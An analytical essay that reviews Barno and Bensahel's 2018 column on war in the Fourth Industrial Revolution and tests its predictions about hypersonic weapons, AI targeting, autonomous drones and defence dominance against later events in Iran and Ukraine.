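# David Barno and Nora Bensahel on War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution

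## The 2018 column and its argument

*War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* is a short opinion column by David Barno, a retired lieutenant general of the US Army, and Nora Bensahel, a political scientist. It appeared on 19 June 2018 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence and foreign policy. Barno and Bensahel argued that artificial intelligence, robotics and other new technologies would transform how armies fight, and that officers might be "largely unaware" that they were nearing the end of a familiar era. They offered no data and qualified many of their predictions with "may" or "could".

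"War in the Fourth Industrial Revolution" was an instalment of Strategic Outpost, Barno and Bensahel's monthly column. Barno commanded US and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, so he had the kind of experience that he and Bensahel tell officers not to rely on too heavily. Bensahel had worked at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Both held posts at American University in 2018 and later taught at Johns Hopkins.

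### From a Chinese general to a new kind of war

Barno and Bensahel begin with a remark by He Lei, a Chinese general about to retire, who suggested that China's greatest military weakness against the United States was that it had never fought a real war. Its new weapons, jets and ships had not been used in combat, its army still relied on conscripts, and its forces would be "ridden with doubts until they get into a real fight".

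Barno and Bensahel partly agree with General He. Senior US generals had often served two or more combat tours, ranging from conventional battles to long campaigns against guerrillas. But Barno and Bensahel call the past a "subconscious compass", because officers who have spent their careers on one sort of war tend to picture the next as a version of it. A war between great powers may have very little in common with the recent ones, in which case the American lead in experience would be worth less than General He supposed.

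To explain why the next war would be so different, Barno and Bensahel draw on *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) by Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly Davos meeting. In their summary, the first industrial revolution ran from 1760 to 1840 and brought the steam engine, railways and machine manufacturing. The second, from about 1870 to 1914, brought electricity and mass production. The third brought semiconductors, computers and the internet in the last decades of the 20th century, and the fourth began in about 2000. (Schwab's own dates are a little looser, and he starts the third in the 1960s.) Schwab distinguishes the fourth by technologies that blur the line between the physical, digital and biological domains.

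Schwab gives three reasons for counting the fourth industrial revolution as a separate revolution. It moves at an exponential pace, while the earlier ones were linear. It combines many technologies at once, and changes who people are as well as what they do. And it transforms whole systems, from companies to countries. Barno and Bensahel repeat all three reasons and call the case convincing. They add that surprisingly little of the discussion seems to have reached the US military. Schwab, by contrast, had complained that people *outside* governments and the defence industry talked about security too little.

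Barno and Bensahel connect industrial change to war through a distinction that soldiers take from Carl von Clausewitz, the 19th-century Prussian theorist. The nature of war is what lasts, such as its violence, its political purpose and the role of chance, while the character of war is how people fight, which changes. They reason that ways of fighting shift as societies do, so a revolution that remakes society will remake the character of war. They say only that the nature of war "may remain constant", though by the end of the column they are sure that the next major conflict will show all of war's enduring human qualities.

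The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, said the column was about "the nature of future wars", although Barno and Bensahel had avoided claiming that war's nature would change. The political scientist Risa Brooks expected AI, robotics and biotechnology to reshape war's character, and noted speculation that they might reshape its nature too.

Barno and Bensahel then name five changes, which they describe as "already transfiguring the battlefields of the 21st century":

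1. Space and cyberspace have become places to fight, and no war has yet fully tested them.
2. Artificial intelligence and robotics may speed up operations so much that an effective response means taking people out of the decision cycle, the sequence of detecting something, judging it, deciding what to do and acting.
3. Cheap weapons, above all drones, bring back mass, the fighting power that comes from large numbers of soldiers or weapons, and may favour the defender.
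4. A new generation of high-tech weapons, such as railguns and hypersonic missiles, will reach further and strike faster.
5. An "unknown x-factor" remains, in the form of secret technologies that their owners reveal only once a major war has begun.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can stop it. The difference between these arrangements can be a difference in software. Schwab's example is the SGR-A1, an armed Samsung robot on the border between the two Koreas. Human operators controlled it when he wrote, but with the right programming it could have found and engaged people by itself. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, as distinct from many drones that people fly separately. A legacy system is an older weapon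 or platform that still takes money and attention from newer ones.

### Space and cyberspace

Barno and Bensahel argue that nobody can know how a fight in space and cyberspace would go, or how badly it would damage a modern society, because there are no past battles to study and no lessons-learned documents. They also argue that such a fight will hinder, and could debilitate, US operations on land, at sea and in the air, because the communications and support systems for those operations rely almost entirely on satellites and computer networks.

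The claim about dependence is stronger than the claim about ignorance because it describes how the US military had built itself and needs no forecast about tactics. One well-documented war would weaken the claim about ignorance by supplying some of the missing lessons, but some uncertainty would remain however many precedents there were. In cyberspace, as Schwab points out, the victim may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place, and governments have no agreed list of what counts as one. Participants at Davos discussed the same problem in 2016. The World Economic Forum's *3 technologies that will transform warfare* gives the example of the 2014 Sony hack, which the US government blamed on North Korea after first saying that it did not know who was responsible. Such disputes can themselves lead to escalation.

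*10 trends for the future of warfare*, which Kaspersen, Eide and Shetler-Jones wrote for the Forum later the same year, describes a different difficulty in space. Even a very limited strike on a satellite would probably scatter debris and damage systems that other countries use. More than 70 nations were operating satellites by then, so an attacker can't easily confine the harm to the enemy and may also hurt itself.

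### The new weapons, and what became of them

Barno and Bensahel hedge least about the fourth change. They write that railguns, directed energy weapons, hyper-velocity projectiles and hypersonic missiles *will* increase the speed, range and destructive power of conventional weapons "beyond anything previously imaginable". They also thought China had an advantage in this area because it could adopt the newest weapons without having to support so many old ones.

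A railgun fires a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. The US Navy spent about $500 million on one over 15 years, never got it to sea, and cancelled it in July 2021, according to Kazianis (2026), in *China Bolted an Electromagnetic Railgun to the Bow of a Type 072III*. The American barrel had to be replaced after roughly 24 shots, while researchers in China say their gun has fired 120 times in a row without failing. China had put a railgun on a landing ship in December 2017, six months before the column appeared. Japan has since hit a target vessel with a ship-mounted railgun, which Forces News, in *Furious firepower*, called a naval first. This is progress, but a gun on one ship and a hit in a trial are still some way from a weapon that a fleet depends on.

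Kazianis also argues for the railgun on cost. A hypervelocity projectile costs an estimated $25,000 to $85,000, while a Harpoon anti-ship missile costs $1.4 million. If a warship could shoot down incoming missiles with these projectiles, it could afford to keep firing.

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, have gone further. The boost-glide type uses a rocket to accelerate a glider, which then manoeuvres towards its target. Bloomberg Government reported in *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) that Russia and China had deployed hypersonic weapons by April 2026 and the United States was still behind. By then, US officers had asked to send the Army's Dark Eagle missile to the Middle East for possible use against Iran.

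The first Dark Eagle battery was due in 2023. In October 2025, Judson (2025) reported in *US Army's first hypersonic battery to be fully equipped by December* that it would have all eight of its missiles within weeks. It was not until the end of November 2026 that Forces News, in *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General*, quoted Lieutenant General Frank Lozano as saying the system was "fully fielded". The missile has a range of more than 1,700 miles and is hard to intercept because its glider flies low and changes course.

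The US Navy has had more trouble. It is two years behind in fitting hypersonic missiles to three Zumwalt-class destroyers, according to Peck (2026) in *US Navy 2 years behind on hypersonic missile installation on Zumwalt destroyers*. It also cancelled HALO, a separate air-launched anti-ship missile, mainly because of its cost, as Defence Industry Europe reported in *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*.

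Directed energy, mainly lasers, is in between. Keller (2026) judged in *The US Navy is full speed ahead on building a laser fleet* that the American campaign against Iran may have strengthened the case for lasers, but that putting one on every ship may take longer than the Navy expected.

Barno and Bensahel picked weapons that the major powers later pursued, and they were right to worry that the United States would be slow. But they were too confident about the effect those weapons would have. Their explanation for China's lead fits the wider record only loosely, since Russia fielded hypersonic weapons despite its huge Soviet inheritance, and Japan, a democracy with ordinary civilian oversight, got a railgun to work at sea.

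### Secrets kept for the first day of war

The "unknown x-factor" is the hardest of the five to test. Barno and Bensahel expect that both sides will probably reveal secret technologies in the next major war, and that nobody can predict the effect. Such a technology could make existing weapons useless or hand one side a surprise victory. They add that a secret one side is saving for the first day may already have leaked, in which case that side would go to war relying on a surprise the enemy had prepared for.

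No evidence from peacetime could refute this, and a general warning that surprises will come gives a planner little to act on. The argument needs a reason why a military would hide a powerful weapon when showing it might deter an enemy. Kaspersen and colleagues give one for cyberspace. An offensive cyber capability often depends on a single flaw in the target's systems, which the victim will fix once an attacker has used it, so the attacker can't demonstrate the weapon and keep it. Testing a missile, by contrast, doesn't use up the design. The incentive to hide weapons is therefore strongest in cyberspace, which makes the x-factor more specific than it is in the column.

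Barno and Bensahel also argue that hidden weapons make war more likely, because governments that can't see each other's capabilities misjudge the balance of power. A government that believes it has a lead, but doubts the lead will last, has a reason to strike early.

### Does the argument need a fourth revolution?

Schwab acknowledged that some academics and professionals see only a continuation of the third revolution. One of his own examples helps their case. To show how much faster technology now spreads, he says the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet crossed the globe in less than a decade. Yet he lists the internet among the products of the third revolution. Philbeck and Davis (2019), two of his colleagues at the Forum, conceded in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* that the term and the concept "are not especially academic in nature". They defended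 the concept as a practical mental model and left the question of periods to historians.

Others disliked the label but still worried about the technologies. Cung Vu called the term a buzzword in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a commentary that Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies published less than a month before the column. Vu also warned about Russian AI in cruise missiles and drones, Chinese drone swarms, and image-recognition software that a small change can trick into misreading a stop sign. The speaker in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019) preferred "7th Military Revolution" or "Age of Autonomy", but based the idea on robotics, information science and new materials, and gave the same weight to their convergence. In *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial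 Revolution*, the strategist T.X. Hammes kept Schwab's term and argued that the technologies themselves spread military power to smaller entities.

The five changes don't depend on the label "Fourth Industrial Revolution" either. Barno and Bensahel themselves say that space and cyberspace emerged as domains from the third revolution, and their claims about AI and drones depend on what those technologies can do, whichever revolution they belong to. The column leaves out biology, although Schwab distinguishes the fourth revolution by the fusion of biology with the physical and digital. His pages on international security cover engineered viruses and brain implants for soldiers. In the Davos discussion, bio-weapons ranked alongside autonomous weapons and cyberwar, and a basic laboratory able to make one was estimated to cost about $35,000. The column also omits Schwab's concern with inequality,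 unrest and extremist groups. Barno and Bensahel wrote about how great powers would fight, although Kaspersen and colleagues had warned that a fascination with high-tech weapons can distract from how technology affects the reasons wars start.

Barno and Bensahel's argument depends on the idea of a fourth industrial revolution in one place. They want to show that the next war's battles may be "entirely unprecedented", and that merely incremental change could prove catastrophic. If the new technologies only extend the digital revolution, officers who have already fought with satellites, guided weapons and drones know something useful about what is coming, and gradual change looks more defensible. To dismiss that experience, they need a sharp break with the past, and they rely on Schwab's claim of exponential speed to supply it. Military hardware has not developed that fast. The United States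 began to assess boost-glide weapons in the early 2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and its Army fielded its first battery of them in 2026.

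## Machine speed and human control over killing

Barno and Bensahel also argue from speed. In their one paragraph on AI, they say that keeping up may require "taking humans out of the decision cycle". They accept that letting machines decide to kill people is "fraught with moral peril", but think an army may have to do it to survive, let alone win. They expect adversaries to race for these capabilities.

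The race to automate combat is the only part of the argument that Barno and Bensahel predict without a "may", and the rest depends on it. Combat becomes too fast for people only if somebody automates it, and the main reason to accept the moral peril is the expectation that the enemy will. Barno and Bensahel mention that leading figures in AI and robotics were publicly warning of the dangers, but they propose no safeguard. They also treat all combat alike. The case for removing people is much stronger for a ship's crew, who may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, than for a staff with hours to choose targets for tomorrow's air strikes.

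### Stopping an incoming missile

Warships had automated defences long before 2018. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. US Navy warships have an automatic mode for attacks that may come from several directions at once. Once people switch it on, the system detects threats and shoots them down by itself. Militaries have seldom used these modes in combat, and the limited record includes accidents in 2003, when Patriot air defence batteries killed people on their own side.

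The Pentagon's policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version, which was in force when the column appeared, already allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". They could do this to defend crewed bases and platforms against attacks that were time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defences.

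The next version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), widens that permission. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon can skip this review if an operator supervises it, it attacks only "materiel targets" (equipment), and it intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks on bases with personnel or platforms with people aboard. The 2023 text extends the exemption to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. Protecting a drone is a much weaker reason to let a machine fire by itself than protecting people. The limit to equipment can also still allow a weapon to kill people, because an aircraft with a crew inside is equipment.

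Even outside the exemption, the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, as a later article in War on the Rocks pointed out. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person in the loop. US diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need", the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The directive did provide a safeguard, which Barno and Bensahel didn't discuss, but it consists largely of testing and approvals. An official who believed that survival depended on speed would already have an argument for the waiver.

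The safeguard may soon change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan's (2026) *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, so the 2023 text remained the public rule. Congress has started drafting its own rules, but their final passage is uncertain, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

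### Choosing targets in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how AI changes planned strikes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in all. They used Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence feeds on one display, identifies possible targets and pairs them with weapons.

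The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the Pentagon programme behind Maven, described to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, how people and computers shared the work. When she watched the system's developers in 2023 and 2024, people were present at six points in the cycle that could lead to a lethal attack. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds.

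Manson also cautions that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI". An air force with enough aircraft, missiles and time to prepare a list could hit many targets in a day without AI. The number of targets alone doesn't show how much Maven added, because that would take a comparison with the same force working without it.

Even if AI did set the pace, the pace didn't make human review impossible, because teams can work in parallel. A single team reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and Barno and Bensahel's worry would look justified. But suppose 50 teams divided the targets equally. Each team would then have 72 minutes per target. A staff could also review fixed targets, such as air bases, weeks before the war. None of this helps the ship's crew, who would still have only ten seconds to decide.

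Speed alone therefore doesn't force people out of a planned campaign, though it can make their review shallow. The 72 minutes depend on commanders providing enough trained reviewers. If AI proposed ten times as many targets, the same number of reviewers would have about seven minutes for each. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of sound proposals may also come to trust the next one without checking it. People would still approve every attack, but they might exercise very little judgment in doing so.

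Something like this may have happened at Minab, where a strike on a school killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) and other press accounts, citing US officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

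The press has reported different explanations for the strike. Outdated intelligence can mislead a reviewer with or without AI. If somebody ignored a specific warning, there may have been time to prevent the strike, in which case speed was not the problem. Manson describes an older fatal error involving both people and equipment. In Afghanistan in 2001, the battery ran out in a device US forces were using to call in a strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit the Americans using it. To judge whether AI is rushing decisions, she says, the public would need to know how long the military takes over each one and how many sources it uses to check each target. Without that information, Minab is a reason to worry about shallow review, but we can't conclude that shallow review caused the strike.

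John Arquilla, a longtime professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, questions whether AI gave the United States much of an advantage. He argues that air power failed in Iran even with AI's help. Manson made a similar point in April, citing former defence secretary Jim Mattis's warning that "targetry is no substitute for strategy". By then the count had passed 12,000 targets, and the United States had still not achieved its stated aims.

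This is a good objection to anyone who expects faster targeting to win wars, but a weaker one to Barno and Bensahel, who wrote only that AI "may" confer "powerful operational advantages". An air force can find targets faster and still lose, or fight for aims that bombing can't achieve. The war in Iran was also unlike the one they had in mind, in which great powers on both sides would use AI at speed. Manson, who had imagined such a war between the United States and China, said that the fighting in Iran was not on that "very futuristic scale".

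### What Ukraine automated, and why

Ukraine comes closer, since both sides there adapt quickly and the weaker one is fighting for survival. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Units could often do with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine.

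Lock-on systems help in the last part of the flight, when the drone steers itself into the target. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used, the pilot flies the drone to the area by video, finds a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock-on. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link survives, but the drone doesn't need them. Lock-on defeats the jammers that protect valuable equipment, because they reach only about 200 to 300 metres and the drone locks on from further away. It also helps against moving vehicles, since the video link can lag by two or three seconds.

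Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so they had less to gain than the headline range implies. A strike counted as successful if it landed within what operators call a "reasonable" distance of the target, so a successful strike could disable a tank without destroying it.

For the argument about human control, the hit rate matters less than the fact that a person chose the target and decided to attack it before the machine took over. Ukraine got most of the benefit of automation while people still made the decision that Barno and Bensahel feared people would have to give up. By the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because it engages only targets an operator has selected.

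That arrangement works best when little time passes between the decision and the attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. A person did approve the attack, but only for the situation before the tanks scattered.

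Bondar wrote that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", and in an interview for GZERO's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* she rejected the idea that Ukraine had deployed "killer robots". However, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) later reported in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI identified the targets within an area that people had selected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reported that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

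So people have sometimes been removed from the decision to kill too, but speed doesn't seem to be the reason. The fighting in a field near Bakhmut didn't require reactions in milliseconds. Bondar describes pressure from jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone, and from Russia's larger numbers, which make every Ukrainian soldier harder to replace. Her interviewees called removing soldiers from direct combat a matter of national survival. Barno and Bensahel were right that the need to survive could push an army towards autonomy, but they expected that need to come from the pace of combat.

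### Will adversaries race?

There is some evidence for the race. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous attack drone. In 2026 the Pentagon launched a prize contest for drone swarms that people control by voice. Manson says that xAI and Palantir are taking part and that OpenAI supports two of the bids.

The AI company Anthropic also applied unsuccessfully, although it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said today's best AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for that. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put such models inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Manson doubts that one company's reluctance will slow the others.

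Diplomacy provides similar evidence. Yu (2026) reported in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that American and Russian diplomats cut safeguards from a draft text on AI weapons during the last 15 hours of UN talks in Geneva in September 2026. They removed a requirement that the weapons behave in a "predictable and reliable" way. Tan adds that they also removed human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. Although the two rivals agree on little else, both wanted to keep their options open. The text was not binding, but it could have prepared the way for a treaty.

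Armies can race to build autonomous weapons and still hold back from letting them choose whom to kill. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, the operator had to approve each attack. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

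Holding back is hard to sustain if each side suspects the other of cheating. A rival can't see from outside whether humans approve attacks or only supervise them when the difference is in the software. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that made worse decisions but made them faster. Scharre, who quotes Work's question, calls the danger an arms race in speed, in which armies reluctantly automate because they are afraid of falling behind. Fear of that race also gives both sides a reason to want a limit. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing, but doesn't know how anyone would apply one.

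### Combat too fast to stop

Scharre worries more about what would happen if the race succeeded. Machines already control the fighting in one small area, missile defence, and he expects that area to grow over several decades. Thousands of drones on each side might eventually respond to one another along a whole front. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity". People could then change the general instructions, like coaches at the side of a pitch, but would be too slow to intervene in the fighting.

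Barno and Bensahel ask whether an army could survive a battle fought at machine speed without automating, while Scharre asks how anyone would end one. He compares it to stock markets, where trading programs that react in milliseconds have set off flash crashes, sudden collapses that people could not stop in time. Two sets of autonomous weapons might escalate in the same way and produce a "flash war". Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but two armies have no authority above them that can halt the fighting.

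Scharre also doubts that machines can handle the orders that keep a crisis from becoming a war. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. He knew the warning system was new, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and told his superiors it was a malfunction. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. He allows that an AI system with a wider understanding of the situation might do better than the software of 1983, but he would not rely on it.

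This is a serious objection to treating automation as the safe choice. An army that removes people to survive the first minutes of a battle may lose the means of keeping the battle small. The objection is weakest in missile defence, where the machine destroys incoming weapons and people have the least time to act. But the exemption in Directive 3000.09 can cover more and more of the fighting without being rewritten, because it depends on the kind of attack, and an enemy with enough cheap drones can make saturation attacks an everyday event.

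## Cheap drones, large numbers and the defender's advantage

The third of Barno and Bensahel's five changes is that many more armies will be able to afford the large numbers of weapons that saturation attacks need. They took the idea from T.X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, who argued that the US military had traded mass for precision. Barno and Bensahel expected new technologies, especially 3D printing, to give "a wide range of actors" masses of inexpensive weapons. They also quoted Hammes's view that swarms "may make defense the dominant form of warfare", because it would be much easier to deny an area to an enemy than to use it. Their own advice was that the US military "must move away" from a few exorbitantly expensive weapons towards masses of autonomous drones.

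### How precision became cheap

Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, traces the trade of numbers for precision to the 1980s, when American leaders turned to precision weapons to offset the larger forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The weapons were devastating against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. But they and the aircraft and ships that carried them kept getting more expensive, so the United States built fewer.

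Hammes thought armies would soon be able to have both numbers and precision. In 2014 a team at the University of Virginia printed a drone body in a day, then added a motor, two batteries and an Android phone for guidance. The drone cost $800, flew by itself and had a range of about 30 miles. Hammes estimated that a factory with 1,000 fast printers could make 100,000 bodies a day, which would leave assembly and shipping as the bottlenecks.

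A small drone can carry only a small warhead, and Hammes describes three ways to overcome that limit. The drone can set off something already explosive, such as an ammunition dump or a fuelled aircraft. It can carry a shaped charge that fires a slug of metal, and even a three-ounce charge can pierce half an inch of steel. Or many drones can hit the same target until the damage adds up.

Hammes was right about the cost, but Ukraine achieved it without a thousand printers. In a 2024 interview with the Institute for National Strategic Studies, he said he was surprised by how quickly people had adapted. Ukrainian carpenters were building wooden drones, powered by outboard motors, that could fly 750 kilometres to attack Russian oil facilities.

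### Why the defender might gain

Hammes argues that anything that moves reveals its position. Attackers have to move, while defenders can hide, watch through sensors that emit nothing, and stay silent until they fire. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) thinks a defender might launch hundreds or thousands of drones against each attacking brigade. He compares this to the First World War, when crossing open ground became so dangerous that both sides dug trenches.

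He applied the argument to six domains. Around the start of 2026, shortly before the war in Iran, he updated his conclusions in the National Defense University slides *The Changing Character of Warfare*.

| Domain | Hammes's argument in 2021 | His later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defenders can watch from prepared positions, while attackers must move and reveal themselves | Defence dominates |
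| Sea | Missiles on land are easier to hide than ships, so defenders gain near coasts and in straits; far from shore the advantage returns to the attacker | Mixed |
| Air | Crewed aircraft need large bases that missiles and drones can hit; lasers on the ground can draw on the power grid | Defence dominates |
| Space | Many small satellites are harder to knock out, and quicker to replace, than a few large ones | Contested |
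| Cyberspace | Experts disagree; attackers are good at stealing data but have had limited success at causing damage | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic spectrum | Defenders on land can communicate by fibre-optic cable and run jammers off the grid | Contested |

Hammes has become less confident about space, where he gave the defender the advantage in 2021. He also argues that a defender can stop an air campaign by destroying the bases it flies from with missiles, but an aggressor could use the same missiles against the defender's bases on the first day of a war.

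Hammes himself calls large bases the exception to the dominance of the defence, because they are easy to find. A second exception is Azerbaijan's successful attack on Armenian forces in 2020. Hammes says it succeeded because the attacker had adopted modern weapons and ideas and the defender had not. He may well be right, but this makes his theory harder to test, since one could explain almost any successful attack the same way.

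A country can also deny an area to the enemy and still be in danger. Imagine an island that imports most of its food and has enough drones and missiles to sink any invasion fleet. If the enemy could sink any cargo ship in the same way, neither side could use the sea, but only the islanders would go hungry because they depend on imports.

Hammes still thinks the change favors the United States, which is on the defensive in both Asia and Europe. China and Russia would have to seize territory that the US and its allies would only have to hold. He doubts that lasers would restore the attacker's advantage by defeating drone swarms, because a laser that can destroy thousands of drones can probably also destroy the much smaller number of aircraft and guided bombs that an attacker would send.

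### From the Korean War to Tower 22

Barno and Bensahel (2018) had already applied the idea to American soldiers two months before the column. *The U.S. Military's Dangerous Embedded Assumptions* questioned whether the United States could still protect its ground forces from air attack. No enemy had significantly attacked them from the air since the Korean War, largely because the US Air Force had put opposing air forces out of action. But even if the Air Force did so again, the skies might still be full of long-range missiles, "cheap explosive-laden quadcopters" and autonomous swarms.

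On 28 January 2024 a one-way attack drone killed three US soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. In March, Barno and Bensahel (2024) argued in *Drones, the Air Littoral, and the Looming Irrelevance* that the attack had ended almost 70 years of unbroken American air superiority. Their larger claim was that in Ukraine masses of drones now dominated the air littoral, the airspace between the ground and the altitudes where crewed aircraft usually fly, and had "wrested command of the air away from manned aircraft". They expected the US Air Force to find air superiority very difficult, if not impossible, to achieve in future wars, yet thought it was doing the least of the services about the threat. The Army, by contrast, had cancelled a reconnaissance helicopter after spending $2 billion on it and was buying 600 drones designed to destroy other drones.

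Barno and Bensahel's 2024 claim that the Air Force had lost control of the sky goes well beyond their 2018 warning that drones might kill soldiers even if the Air Force won that control. Tower 22 supports only the earlier claim, because air superiority means freedom from *prohibitive* interference, and one drone reaching a base with limited defences is not prohibitive. Ukraine is better evidence for the 2024 claim, but neither side there had an air force like the American one for drones to displace.

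Barno and Bensahel also compare costs, using estimates that Hammes had posted on LinkedIn. Buying and operating one F-35A fighter over its lifetime would cost at least $460 million, while a Chinese Sunflower attack drone costs about $30,000. They say the money for one jet would buy 16,000 Sunflowers, though the division gives about 15,300. They double their figure to 32,000 because only about half of the F-35As are fully mission capable at any time.

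A bigger problem than the rounding is that the comparison sets the cost of owning a jet for decades against the purchase price of a drone, leaving out the drone's launchers, crews, storage and maintenance. The purchase price of a jet is about $130 million, as much as some 4,300 drones. The doubling allows for jets that don't work but not for drones that crash, lose their way or get shot down. The comparison also leaves out the fact that an F-35A can fly many missions and a Sunflower only one. Hammes's later slides put the jet's lifetime cost at $855 million, enough for 28,500 Sunflowers at the old price, so the ratio depends heavily on how one counts the costs. Even 4,300 drones would give an air defence commander a lot to worry about, though, and Barno and Bensahel could have made their point with that number.

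### An Air Force officer replies

In *The Drone Dilemma and the U.S. Air Force*, published two months later, Lucas (2024) disputed both the history and the blame. Clifford Lucas is an Air Force officer with more than 1,800 combat hours in special operations aircraft. He wrote that if the streak ends when a weapon flies in from the ground and kills soldiers, it ended on 25 February 1991, when an Iraqi Scud missile killed 27 US servicemembers in Saudi Arabia.

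He also argued that air superiority was never the Air Force's job alone. In a 1956 memorandum, the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, made the Army responsible for defending particular places, known as point defence, and the Air Force responsible for defending wider areas. A 1962 agreement let the air commander designate air defence regions, whose commanders would normally leave Army weapons under Army control. The services still argue about this division of duties, but in practice Army units usually deal with incoming missiles and rockets, while fighters concentrate on enemy aircraft.

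Lucas puts one-way attack drones in the first group. They are launched from the ground at enemy targets, much like surface-to-surface missiles, and he says they "should not simply be considered aircraft because they fly". Fighters can shoot them down, and were doing so over the Red Sea when he wrote, but that isn't the fighters' main task.

Lucas is right about the streak. Barno and Bensahel can't easily object that a Scud doesn't count, because their own 2018 list of threats from the air included surface-to-surface missiles. He also shows that it's unfair to treat a failure of base defence as a failure of the Air Force.

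But the fact that the Army was responsible did not make soldiers at Tower 22 any safer. Lucas doesn't claim that the existing defences were adequate. He concedes that drones are changing the character of war, that the division of duties may no longer suit them, and that the US needs air defences it can afford in large numbers. His comparison with missiles also fits some drones better than others. A quadcopter can hover over a trench, watch for an hour, correct artillery fire and fly home, which no Scud could do. Small drones like this fill the air littoral in Ukraine. Iraq needed a national missile programme to threaten American barracks in 1991, but militias carried out more than 170 drone and missile attacks on US positions in Iraq and Syria after October 2023, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses*.

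### Ukraine: hard to advance, easy to bombard

The ground war in Ukraine looks much as Hammes predicted. According to his slides, drones accounted for 42 percent of the tanks Russia lost in the summer of 2023 and 90 percent of all vehicle kills by early 2024. A zone 30 to 40 kilometres deep has become too dangerous to move in. Drones aren't the only cause, since Hammes had expected such a zone to come from a combination of drones, mines and guided artillery.

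Cheap drones help the attacker in strikes far behind the front. Russia launched about 5,500 Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design, in October 2025, according to the Vandenberg Coalition (2026). Ukraine has damaged so many Russian refineries that Russia has had to import oil from Belarus and divert fuel meant for Siberia to Moscow. Hammes noted in the Atlantic Council's *Small, smart, many and cheaper* that Russia had pulled air defences out of Ukraine to protect sites at home.

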